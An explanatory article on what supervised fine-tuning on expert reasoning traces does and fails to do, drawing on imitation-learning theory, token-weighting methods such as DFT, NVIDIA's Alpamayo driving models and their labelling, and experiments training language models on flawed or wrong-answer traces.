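# The limits of supervised fine-tuning on expert reasoning

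## What it means to train a model on an expert's reasoning

Supervised fine-tuning on expert reasoning teaches an AI model to reason by imitation. Developers collect problems with worked solutions and adjust the model until it assigns those solutions a high probability. Each solution contains a reasoning trace, which is the step-by-step text that many papers call a "chain of thought", and an action, which the trace is supposed to explain. The action may be the answer to a sum, a move in a game, a call to a software tool or the path a car should follow. The expert can be a person, but is often a stronger model and sometimes an automatic labelling system that writes explanations for decisions somebody else made.

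Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is now a routine stage in building models that reason. Researchers disagree about how much of an expert's competence a model acquires when it learns to reproduce the expert's wording.

### Next-token prediction and the SFT loss

A language model processes text as tokens, short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, often a word or part of a word. Based on the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. In pretraining, developers run the model on an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

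A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base received a half-sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied the right name, then continued with text about the governorship of Florida, an executive order and a law on internet gambling. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, answered in two sentences and stopped. Lambert divides this further training, called post-training, into three methods. SFT teaches format and the basics of following instructions, preference tuning shapes style, and reinforcement learning improves performance on tasks where a program can check the result.

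SFT keeps the next-token objective and changes the text. As Hao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Reasoning Models*, describe the usual practice, the training counts errors on the answer and generally ignores the question. For reasoning, each example is a triple: an input $x$, a reasoning trace $r$ and an action $a$. The trace and the action together form one target sequence $y = (r, a)$, and Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, write the loss, the quantity that training makes smaller, as

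$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right]$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the expert's solution, $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, and $p$ is the probability the model assigns to $y_t$ given the input and those tokens. The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training examples.

Suppose the input is "What is 2 × 3 + 1?" and the expert's solution has three tokens. The first two, "6" and "+1", are the trace, and then "7" is the action. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and the logarithm is natural.

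| Expert's token | Probability before training | Loss | Probability after some training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (trace) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| +1 (trace) | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 7 (action) | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Whole solution | 0.36 | 1.02 | 0.68 | 0.38 |

The bottom row gives the product of the probabilities and the sum of the losses. Before training, the model would write exactly this solution on its own 36% of the time. Training raises that to 68% and lowers the loss from 1.02 to 0.38. The calculation is the same for a real trace, which may have thousands of tokens. It doesn't depend on whether the expert was right. If the expert had written "5" for the product in the solution, the same procedure would have raised the probability of "5".

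### Where the traces come from and what they are for

People wrote or corrected much of the early reasoning data. Hao and colleagues describe human annotation as high in quality but prohibitively expensive, especially for step-by-step solutions, and their survey describes a shift towards data produced by language models. Some approaches combine the two, for example by having a model draft the annotations and people correct the bad ones.

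The most common replacement for the human expert is a stronger model, called the teacher. Developers have it solve a large set of problems and save what it writes. They can also filter out solutions with wrong answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes sampling many solutions to a problem, keeping those that reach the correct answer and fine-tuning on them. These solutions may even come from an earlier version of the model being trained, which is an expert only in a loose sense.

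Automatic labelling addresses a different shortage, where there are plenty of recorded actions but no reasoning. Human drivers, for example, leave a record of their steering but no commentary, so the reasons have to be added afterwards. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) used human annotators and GPT-5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to do this for driving clips. In 2026 NVIDIA released a larger driving model, Alpamayo 2 Super, that can write such labels for other developers' recordings, so its explanations can be used to train other models.

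Developers use the traces mainly in two ways. One is distillation, which transfers reasoning from a large teacher model to a smaller student. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists it among the common recipes for open models, in which the student trains on the teacher's traces with the loss above and needs no reinforcement learning afterward. Distillation appeals to developers because it saves compute, since the teacher does the searching and the student only has to reproduce the result.

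The other use is preparation for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the standard example. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), its developers began with a "cold start", training the model on only some thousands of long worked examples. These taught it to separate its reasoning from its final answer and made the reinforcement learning that followed more stable. Reinforcement learning straight from the pretrained model tended to produce mixed languages and repetitive loops. The developers kept the set of examples small to avoid fixing the style of reasoning too early.

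The stages can also repeat. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the DeepSeek-R1 recipe as SFT, reinforcement learning, a second round of SFT on the model's own best outputs, and more reinforcement learning. It finds much the same sequence in the reports on Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba. The recipe for Beam, a more recent model, is similar. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a short SFT phase that establishes the format of responses and tool calls and "seeds reasoning behaviors", followed by large-scale reinforcement learning to develop them.

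A criticism of SFT therefore does not apply equally to every model trained with it. A distilled student may have no later training stage that could remove the faults it copied. In a model like Beam, SFT plays a smaller role, and the faults that matter are those that persist through the next stage of training or influence its direction.

### Reinforcement learning as the comparison

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model trains on its own attempts, each of which receives a score called a reward. For reasoning, developers favour tasks where a program can check the outcome, such as maths problems with known answers. The de facto standard algorithm, according to *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025), is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes several complete attempts, or rollouts, at one problem, and GRPO compares their rewards. *RARL* (2025), a paper on medical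 image reasoning, gives the usual formula: the advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives an example of four attempts with rewards of 1, 0, 0.5 and 1. The average is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.41, so the advantages are roughly +0.9, −1.5, −0.3 and +0.9. Training makes the two successful attempts more probable and the failed one much less probable. The half-right attempt also becomes less probable, because its reward is below the group's average. GRPO keeps the changes small by limiting how much credit any single update can take and by penalising drift from a reference model, which is typically the model as SFT left it. In this basic form, nobody supplies a trace for the model to copy, and an attempt can earn full reward with wording no expert ever used.

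### Models that explain their driving

Much of the evidence on what SFT does comes from language models. The rest comes from driving models that give a reason before they steer. A driving vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera input, writes text and outputs a path for the car.

Alpamayo-R1 is both an NVIDIA paper and the model it describes. In the paper's experiments, the model receives images from two forward-facing cameras and the car's own recent motion. It writes a short trace linking a driving decision to its causes, then produces a path of 64 points, ten per second. In the SFT triple, the images and motion are $x$, the trace is $r$, and the path is $a$. For training, NVIDIA encodes the path as 128 tokens, with one acceleration and one curvature (how sharply the path bends) for each point. The loss covers both the trace tokens and the path tokens.

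On the road, generating 128 tokens one after another would be too slow, so a separate component produces the path, using the internal state the language model built up while processing the images and writing the trace. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes two training losses, a next-token loss for the trace and, for the path, a loss that trains the component to turn random noise into the right sequence of accelerations and curvatures.

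In one of NVIDIA's examples, a car reaches an all-way stop. In the model's trace, the car slows and stops because of the sign and the traffic. It must yield to a black SUV and a white pickup in the junction, and after stopping it accelerates and continues straight in its lane. In the path that follows the trace, the car lets the vehicles that arrived earlier go first. As numbers, such a path is a run of negative accelerations until the speed reaches zero, a wait, and then positive accelerations with the curvature close to zero.

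Driving vision-language-action models are useful here because their explanations can be checked against the path they produce. If the text announces a stop, for example, the path shows whether the car slows down. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) treats such an explanation as making two claims, that the stated reason contributes to the manoeuvre and that the object it names is a relevant cause. A researcher can test both by editing the text or the picture and measuring in metres how far the path moves. With an essay or a mathematical proof, someone has to read the text and judge whether the conclusion matches the reasoning, and readers differ.

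NVIDIA's training data makes the comparison even easier. Each trace contains at most one decision about speed, from a fixed list of seven (such as yielding or following the vehicle in front), and at most one about sideways movement, from a fixed list of eight. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), a study of automatic monitors for such models, gives this well-defined vocabulary as one reason for using Alpamayo 1.5, a later model in the family. Manalu and colleagues use a coarser scheme, sorting each explanation by whether the car should stop, slow, hold its speed or accelerate, and whether it should go left, straight or right.

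The Alpamayo models' reasoning traces are short, about 40 tokens in NVIDIA's timing tests, whereas a language model may use thousands on a hard maths problem, so results for one may not hold for the other. The model names are also misleading, because NVIDIA's paper describes a training process for Alpamayo-R1 that ends with RL, but Manalu and colleagues report that the Alpamayo-R1 they tested had only SFT and that Alpamayo 1.5 has the same architecture with RL added.

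### Four limits that NVIDIA's paper asserts

Under the heading "Why SFT Alone is Insufficient", the Alpamayo-R1 paper, which appeared in November 2025, lists four ways in which imitation falls short:

- Data bias and annotation noise: automatic labels may get causes wrong, and the model then fits the quirks of the labelling instead of learning robust causal reasoning.
- Limited generalisation: the model may memorise common patterns of reasoning without deeper causal understanding, and fail in situations it has not met.
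- Weak visual grounding: predicting the next token does not force the text to agree with the image, so the model may name causes that are not in the scene. This is hallucination, a claim stated as fact that neither the input nor the model's knowledge supports.
- Reasoning–action inconsistency: training on explanation and path together does not explicitly require them to agree, so the text may contradict what the car does.

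The list is a useful outline of the subject, and much of it also applies to language models if "image" is replaced with "problem statement". But it is weak evidence. NVIDIA offers the four points as reasons for the RL stage that comes next in the paper, and hedges nearly every one with "may" or "potentially". In the same passage, NVIDIA reports that SFT measurably improved the predicted paths. The later experiments compare SFT alone with SFT plus RL, so they can show that RL helps but not that imitation caused the problems.

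NVIDIA's examples also don't always match the flaws they are meant to illustrate. It uses two scenes to show invented causes. In the clearer one, the SFT model describes ordinary driving behind a red car on a wet road and never mentions the construction barriers ahead. This is a grounding failure, but the model has left something out rather than invented it. The example of inconsistency fits better. In the trace, the car stops at a sign and then accelerates, while the path halts partway and never resumes.

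Each of the four complaints therefore needs its own evidence, and they don't all attribute errors to the same cause. The complaint about annotation noise is mainly about the labels, and better labelling might fix it without changing the loss. The complaints about grounding and consistency concern properties the loss doesn't require, so cleaner data might reduce the errors without removing their cause. Generalisation is the most contested of the four. Yu and colleagues, who define the same loss, claim that training on long traces forces a model to learn causal structure instead of exploiting surface correlations, although their introduction lists severe overfitting and limited generalisation among the faults of standard SFT. NVIDIA's complaint about memorised patterns is close to the opposite of that claim, and neither statement comes with an experiment that would decide between them.

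## What the training loss rewards and what it ignores

The SFT loss scores the model's prediction of each token in the expert's solution, given the expert's earlier tokens. Researchers call this teacher forcing. In the sum from the previous section, the model is trained to predict "+1" after the expert's "6", even if it would have written "5" on its own. After training, the model predicts each token given its own earlier tokens. If it does write "5", it continues from a line that may not appear in any training example.

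The loss puts no direct constraint on what the model does in situations missing from the training data. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, prove this for a simplified case. They treat planning as finding a route through a network of points, and assume that the model's next step depends only on its current point and its target. If 7 out of 10 training routes to a given target leave a certain point by the same exit, the SFT loss is lowest when the model takes that exit 70% of the time. If a combination of point and target never occurs in the data, every prediction gives the same loss. Pretraining and similar examples will still give a large language model a sensible guess in many such cases, but SFT has not tested that guess against an expert example.

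### How errors accumulate

The classical analysis of this problem comes from imitation learning, where a robot or game-playing program learns from recorded behaviour. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of pure imitation can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the result as

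$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps, $\hat\pi$ is the learner and $\pi^*$ is the expert. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the learner departs from the expert in a situation the expert would encounter. Each step costs between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes nothing about the learner's behaviour after a mistake, so the bound has to cover the worst case, in which every step after the first mistake incurs the maximum cost. The first mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps and can affect up to $T$ steps, which gives the $T^2$ factor.

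The bound is an upper limit, but in some problems the number of mistakes does grow quadratically. Ross and colleagues cite an example from Kääriäinen (2006) that is close to teacher forcing. The learner trains to predict the next output from the previous correct output, then has to predict from its own outputs. With an error rate of 1%, their formula gives about 0.5 expected mistakes in 10 steps and about 29 in 100 steps, or some 55 times as many mistakes for a task ten times as long.

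Their remedy is the DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) algorithm. Developers first train the learner on the expert's demonstrations. Then they let the learner act, record the situations it reaches and ask the expert what it would have done in each one. They add these answers to the data, retrain on the combined set and repeat. The learner now does worse than the expert by at most about $uT\varepsilon$, plus a constant, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can worsen the result if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

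If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, $u$ stays small and the cost grows roughly in proportion to length. If one wrong action can ruin the whole task, $u$ may be as large as $T$, in which case the cost again grows with the square of the length. The error rate now covers the situations the learner reaches, so the guarantee is only useful if the learner can imitate the expert there. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which large neural networks don't generally have. The expert must also remain available, which for long reasoning traces means asking a person or a teacher model how to continue thousands of half-wrong solutions.

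### Is a long solution bound to fail?

A simpler calculation raises a similar worry. If a model has an independent 1% chance of making an error at each step, and any error is fatal, its chance of getting through 100 steps is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, and its chance of getting through 1,000 is about 0.004%. Models solve problems with traces of thousands of tokens, so either their error rate per token is far below 1% or many of their errors aren't fatal.

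The low error rate has theoretical support. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that under four conditions, pure imitation can keep the learner's shortfall from growing quadratically with length. The learner trains with the logarithmic loss, which is the SFT loss, and uses the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. The expert is deterministic (it always acts the same way in the same situation), and the learner's class of models includes one that matches the expert exactly. For a given number of demonstrations, the shortfall then grows at most linearly with length when every step carries its own reward. When the total reward has a fixed range, as with a single mark for the final answer, their bound doesn't grow with length.

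The training loss for a whole solution is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model writes it. With a 1% error rate per step, a solution of 100 steps has a loss of about 1.005, so the model writes it with probability $e^{-1.005}$, or about 37%. If training brings the loss for the whole solution down to 0.1, the model reproduces it about 90% of the time, whether it has 100 steps or 10,000. Length alone is therefore no obstacle, though a complicated expert may take many examples to learn.

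Reasoning data can break at least two of these conditions. First, people and language models vary in how they word the same solution. For experts with this kind of randomness, Foster and colleagues find that quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case when every step carries a reward, although a condition similar to DAgger's small $u$ restores linear growth. Second, a small student may be unable to represent a large teacher. For this case, Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, compare the trained model with the best one the student could have become. They find that the factor by which the trained model can fall short grows at least in proportion to length for any objective in the style of next-token prediction. The old worry about compounding errors therefore applies most to distillation into much smaller models.

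### Noticing and repairing a mistake

The 37% calculation also assumes that the model never corrects a wrong step, but a reasoning model can write "let me check that" and redo a line. If the model in the example corrected half its errors, its chance of getting through 100 steps without an uncorrected error would rise from 37% to 61%. If it corrected nine in ten, the chance would be 90%.

Results are mixed on whether models learn this from demonstrations. In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers, one on traces that included checking and retrying and the other on traces without them. On three-digit by five-digit problems, which neither had trained on, the first version scored 94% and the second 6%. The demonstrations of checking and retrying clearly helped,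 but the first version's score fell to 49% when the second number had six digits and to 4% when it had seven.

Zhao and colleagues trace much of the collapse to the decision about whether to try again. On the harder problems, the fine-tuned model almost never rejected a wrong answer, while a model they trained with RL still rejected 40–60% of its wrong answers. By their formula for overall accuracy, a model that gets 20% of problems right on the first attempt, never discards a right answer and rejects half of its wrong ones reaches 33%. The formula makes the favorable assumption that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but a model may well repeat its mistake.

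They also report a more discouraging experiment by Kang and colleagues (2025), who varied how many of the training traces contained a wrong answer that the expert then corrected. The rate at which the trained models turned a wrong answer into a right one hardly moved:

| Share of corrective examples | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 3.6% |

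Models trained on traces with the most reflection outperformed those trained on traces with the least by about 4 percentage points, but nearly all of that gain came from better first answers. Part of the gain in the multiplication experiment may also have come from better first answers.

Traces in which an expert corrects a mistake have two weaknesses as training data. The model's own mistakes may look different from the expert's, a mismatch that Zhao and colleagues say earlier work on self-correction identified. The ordinary loss also raises the probability of every token in a trace, including the mistake. Leaving mistakes out doesn't solve the problem, though. The survey by Yu and colleagues describes models that trained only on the shortest correct paths and did not learn to backtrack, along with some evidence that keeping wrong steps in the traces helps. Demonstrations seem most likely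 to teach a model to correct itself when the errors in them resemble its own and the new problems are close to the training problems.

### Why rare tokens dominate

Teacher forcing determines which situations the model practises on. The logarithm in the loss determines how hard training pushes on each token. For every token in its vocabulary, a language model computes a raw score called a logit, and it converts these scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Let $z$ be the logit of the expert's token and $p$ its probability. Then

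$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z} = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = \frac{1}{p}\cdot p(1-p) = 1-p$$

SFT maximises $\log p$, where $p is the probability the model gives the expert's token, so the gradient on that token's logit is $1-p$. Suppose instead that the model writes one token itself and earns a reward of 1 if it matches the expert's, and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is $p$, so the gradient is $p(1-p)$. The extra factor of $p$ appears because the model earns a reward only when it writes the expert's token, which happens a fraction $p$ of the time. Wang and colleagues prove a related result for whole routes. If a correct route earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the basic form of RL has the same loss as SFT on the model's own correct attempts.

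| Probability of the expert's token | Force under SFT | Force when maximising expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

Under SFT, a token with a probability of 0.01 gets about twice as much force as one with a probability of 0.5. When training maximises expected reward, it gets about a twenty-fifth as much. In a trace of 100 tokens, where 95 have a probability of 0.99 and five have a probability of 0.01, the five unlikely tokens receive 84% of the total force under SFT and 5% under expected reward.

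The loss on a token depends only on $p$, the probability the model assigns to it, so training pushes equally hard on all equally improbable tokens. A developer wants a strong push when the token is the substitution that makes a proof work, but not when it is a typing error, a wrong number or an unusual connective the expert happens to like. The loss also gives no extra weight to the action, which may be only a few tokens after a very long trace.

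The comparison simplifies RL, which normally scores whole attempts and, in GRPO, also compares them with one another. Even so, a model that trains on its own attempts is rarely rewarded for text it would hardly ever write, so it learns little from rare insights and is also less exposed to rare noise.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, propose to remove the imbalance by multiplying each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token. They call the method Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), and its loss for one token is

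$$-\,\mathrm{sg}(p)\,\log p$$

The "sg" stands for stop-gradient, which means training treats this copy of $p$ as a fixed number. The gradient on the logit then has size $p \times (1-p)$, the same as if the developers had maximised $p$ instead of its logarithm. The change takes one line of code and doesn't require a reward model or any answers generated by the model being trained.

Wu and colleagues describe the problem with SFT as a hidden weight of $1/p$ that makes gradients excessively large for improbable tokens. But the gradient on the logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so an imbalance between tokens describes the problem better than exploding gradients.

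In their main experiment they fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked maths problems and averaged the scores over 16 runs. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where AIME24 is a set of 30 problems from a hard American school competition:

| Training | AIME24 | Average of five maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.68% | 21.25% |
| SFT | 2.48% | 23.62% |
| DFT | 8.56% | 37.15% |

The AIME24 column is weak evidence, despite being the more striking, because it covers only 30 problems. SFT lowered the model's score by a little over one correct answer per run, and DFT raised it by about half of one. The averages are more informative, and they show that SFT helped slightly overall and DFT helped much more.

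Some of SFT's poor performance came from the data. When Wu and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on traces from DeepSeek-R1, with wrong answers filtered out, SFT raised the average score from 15.92% to 29.16%, compared with 18.01% on the original data. The AIME24 score did not change, and DFT was still ahead with an average of 38.19%. The new run also made three passes over its data, so the traces may not account for all of the improvement.

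The theory behind DFT only loosely explains its success. Wu and colleagues derive the correction for whole solutions, which would mean weighting each solution by its total probability. When they tried this on the 1.5B model, it did not help, averaging 15.75%, because the probability of an entire solution is tiny. Weighting each token separately gave an average of 31.58%. After DFT training, the tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly function words and punctuation, such as "the" and commas. This suggests that much of what DFT stops the model from copying is the expert's phrasing.

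But DFT also weakens the training signal when the expert knows something the model doesn't. If the model gives the correct name in a factual answer a probability of 0.01, the gradient from that name is a hundredth as large under DFT as under SFT. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from search-engine users, Wu and colleagues found that SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. In their survey, Yu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems and warn that confidence-based weighting suppresses new facts and poorly represented subjects. They cite Wu and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

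Later methods in the survey differ in which tokens they emphasize. One computes the loss only on tokens the model already assigns high probability, and another only on those with the highest loss. RankTuner also uses how spread out the model's predictions are, and gives more weight to an expert token when the model assigned it low probability and was confident in something else. Such a token may be a fact the model has wrong or a mistake by the expert, and we can't tell which from the model's probabilities alone.

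## Errors, hindsight and unsuitable teachers in the training data

An expert's trace can be poor training data for three reasons. It may contain false statements, such as a multiplication error or a pedestrian who isn't there. Its author may have known the outcome and worked backwards to a reason. Or it may be sound but suit a particular student model badly because of how the expert writes or searches for an answer. Fact-checking addresses only the first problem, since the other two can occur in traces that contain only true statements.

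### Faults in earlier driving datasets

NVIDIA made its own training traces because it was dissatisfied with the existing datasets of driving explanations. *Alpamayo-R1* criticises some of these explanations for being vague about what the car should do. One explanation describes a person pushing a trolley towards the car and ends with "Please be cautious." A driver could follow that advice by braking, moving over or carrying on at the same speed, so it gives almost no information about the car's path.

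Other explanations give superficial reasons. One, about a car travelling fast on a highway, mentions that it is sunny and that there are no traffic lights or pedestrians. These details may be true, and a model can lower its loss by learning to write them, but they don't explain the car's behaviour.

NVIDIA also objects to explanations that cite causes from future frames, which labellers can write when they see the whole clip. If a car slows beside a parked van and a child runs out from behind it two seconds later, a labeller may write that the car slowed for the child. The model then has to predict the word "child" from frames that show only a van. Its loss is lowest when it mentions children about as often as the labellers did in similar scenes, so it learns to invent causes.

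NVIDIA illustrates these faults with examples and doesn't count them, so it is unclear how much of the older data they affect.

### How NVIDIA labels a driving decision

In *Alpamayo-R1*, labelling starts with identifying the moment of decision. NVIDIA selects 20-second clips in which the car makes an explicit decision, and each training example covers the two seconds before the decision moment and the six seconds after it. When the car reacts to something, the decision moment is usually half a second before its motion changes. If it starts braking at second 10, the decision moment is second 9.5 and the example runs from 7.5 to 15.5. For situations that develop slowly, such as waiting for a gap before changing lanes, annotators mark a range of times.

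A human annotator then works in two stages. In the first, the annotator sees only the two seconds of history and records anything that might influence the decision, such as other road users, signals, lane markings or roadworks. In the second, the annotator also watches what happened next, rejects the example if the driving was illegal or unsafe, and picks the decision from the closed lists of speed and sideways manoeuvres. The annotator then writes a trace using only the causes recorded in the first stage, plus any relevant route instruction or traffic rule.

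Suppose the labelled car stops behind another car at a red light. NVIDIA's rules give preference to the immediate cause, so the trace should name the car ahead. If the labelled car were first in the queue, the trace should name the light. If nothing in the history explains the decision, the annotator marks the cause as unobserved. A second annotator checks every label, and experienced auditors also review 10–20% of them.

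However, NVIDIA says that people verified only about 10% of the labels, and it generates the rest automatically. A program detects changes in the car's motion, such as from steady speed to gentle braking, and treats each one as a decision moment. GPT-5 then receives the video at two frames per second, along with the car's path and the detected manoeuvres. NVIDIA instructs it to look for causes in the two seconds of history (about four frames) and to use the six seconds of future to determine what the decision was. It ranks the causes by importance and keeps only those that directly influenced the decision.

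The closed list of decisions excludes "be cautious", and the two-second limit should keep the text from mentioning unseen children. But GPT-5 still uses hindsight, because it has the information that the car braked when it chooses which visible object was the cause. If a cyclist, a speed bump and a slowing car are all in view, it can pick whichever best fits the braking, but the recording doesn't show which one the driver was responding to.

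### What the quality figures measure

NVIDIA also uses GPT-5 to grade the traces. On 2,000 examples, GPT-5 answers true-or-false questions about the decision, whether causes are present and whether those causes explain the decision. *Alpamayo-R1* reports 92% agreement between GPT-5's evaluation and human evaluation of the same labels.

The labels could be much better or much worse than 92% correct, because that figure measures only how often the grader agrees with people. If people accept nine labels in ten, a grader that accepts everything agrees with them 90% of the time and catches no errors. The risk of missed errors is greater here because GPT-5 is grading its own labels, and an overall agreement rate doesn't show whether it tends to miss its own mistakes. Human graders can only judge whether a reason is plausible given the recording.

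By this method, the structured traces had a causal relationship score 132.8% higher than free-form traces, or about 2.33 times as high. NVIDIA gives no baseline, so we can't tell whether its structured traces were good. If the free-form traces scored 20%, the structured ones scored 47% and failed more than half of the causal judgements, but if the free-form traces scored 40%, the structured ones scored 93%. Assuming the maximum is 100%, the free-form traces scored at most 43%, which is poor. Part of the gain may also come from the format, because the structured traces have to state a decision and its causes, which are what the grader looks for.

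### Reasons written from a known answer

Developers were generating reasons for known outcomes before NVIDIA applied the idea to driving. The most commonly cited example is STaR, the "Self-Taught Reasoner" of Zelikman and colleagues (2022), which Yu and colleagues list among the methods for producing reasoning traces. It starts from questions with known answers but no worked solutions. The model attempts each question, and the developers keep the traces that reach the right answer as training data. Where the model fails, it receives the correct answer as a hint and writes a trace that leads to it. The developers remove the hint before training, so the example looks as if the model had found the answer unaided. They then fine-tune the model and repeat the process.

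Checking the final answer is a weak test of a trace written this way. Suppose a model computes 2 × 3 as 5 in the earlier problem of 2 × 3 + 1. If it is given the answer 7, it can write "5", then "+2", then "7". The filter keeps this trace because the final answer matches, even though the steps are wrong.

Bad reasoning can also pass without a hint. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, give an example from Gemma-2-27B-IT, an open model from Google. A student must choose four courses from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin, including English and at least one maths course. The model counts the three programmes that contain English, Algebra and Geometry. It then counts the same three again as "English, Algebra, and another math course" and a third time as "English, Geometry, and another math course", for a total of nine. The correct answer is also nine,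 so the model got full marks, even though it missed the three programmes with Algebra but not Geometry and the three with Geometry but not Algebra.

Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's traces that reached the right answer and judged four of them fundamentally flawed. For a Qwen model, it was two out of ten. These samples are too small to estimate a rate, but they suggest that the problem isn't rare.

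Generating many attempts makes the filter even weaker on hard problems. Chandra and colleagues sampled 64 solutions per problem. If a model has no valid method for a problem but reaches the right answer by luck 5% of the time, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 64 independent attempts passes. Yu and colleagues cite Do and colleagues (2025), who got better results by also selecting for steps that are relevant and follow from the one before. A strict filter can also discard useful material. The survey mentions a coding dataset, OpenCodeReasoning, whose developers found that removing every solution that failed when executed could lower the trained model's performance.

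### Training on damaged traces

Several groups have deliberately trained models on bad traces to see what the models learn. Yu and colleagues describe two such studies from 2025. In one, Dacheng Li and colleagues found that disrupting the structure of the traces did more harm than corrupting their content. In the other, *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues substantially improved a model's reasoning performance with only ten examples whose content was corrupt. Ten corrupt examples can't teach a model much mathematics, so the model presumably learned mainly how to lay out a solution.

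The format of its answers can greatly affect a pretrained model's score. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, tested Llama 3.1 8B before any fine-tuning. It scored 66.49% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 0.47% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options per question. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the model must mostly have failed to give an answer that the marking program could read. Almost any training that teaches it to finish with a readable answer will raise that score, whether or not the reasoning is correct.

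Tian and colleagues then compared right and wrong traces directly. They collected solutions from Qwen3-8B and trained separate copies of each student on those with correct final answers and those with incorrect ones. The maths data contained about 7,200 traces and the MMLU data about 17,400, each split equally between right and wrong, and training made 20 passes over the data. These are the average scores after training on maths:

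| Student | Maths, right traces | Maths, wrong traces | General reasoning, right traces | General reasoning, wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.60% | 37.20% | 41.50% | 52.39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.51% | 53.48% | 51.44% | 66.19% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.24% | 63.75% | 65.85% | 75.81% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.01% | 74.08% | 71.31% | 81.17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.67% | 20.49% | 36.72% | 51.07% |

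Models trained on wrong maths traces scored about 12 percentage points higher on average than models trained on correct ones when tested on general reasoning, which was out-of-distribution. Results on maths were mixed. When Tian and colleagues trained on MMLU and tested on maths, the advantage of wrong traces shrank to about 2 points, and it disappeared for the two largest student models.

They attribute the benefit to variety, since mistakes tend to differ from one another more than correct solutions do. The loss also falls more slowly on wrong traces than on correct ones, which they interpret as less overfitting. Students trained on wrong traces also spread their predictions over more alternatives while reasoning and wrote words such as "wait" and "maybe" more often.

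It is less clear that the errors themselves helped. Tian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the mistakes, and it put 71% of the wrong maths traces (2,599 of 3,660) in a category called "Evaluation System". It classified only 195 as logical errors and 27 as calculation errors. If the category means what its name suggests, many of these traces may have failed because of how the answers were marked. Logical errors were more common in the MMLU data, where they appeared in 47% of the wrong traces, and training on wrong traces helped less there. Difficulty may also matter, since a teacher makes more mistakes on harder problems, so the wrong traces probably cover more of those problems.

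Chandra and colleagues had better control over the amount of error. They asked Gemma-2-27B-IT for completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with right-answer traces in different proportions. They then trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture and tested it on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset:

| Share of completely flawed traces | Best accuracy on MATH |
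|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

Before fine-tuning, the same model solved 12% of the problems, or 17% with four worked examples in the prompt. Training only on flawed traces therefore made it worse. Training on ordinary wrong-answer traces, which the teacher had written while trying to answer correctly, raised its score to 19%. Chandra and colleagues found that many of these traces contained only minor mistakes in otherwise usable reasoning, which would explain the difference.

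The damage did not show in the training loss, which started between 0.55 and 0.59 for every mixture with flawed traces and at 0.57 for the right-answer traces alone. The student could predict fluent nonsense from a related model as easily as a correct solution.

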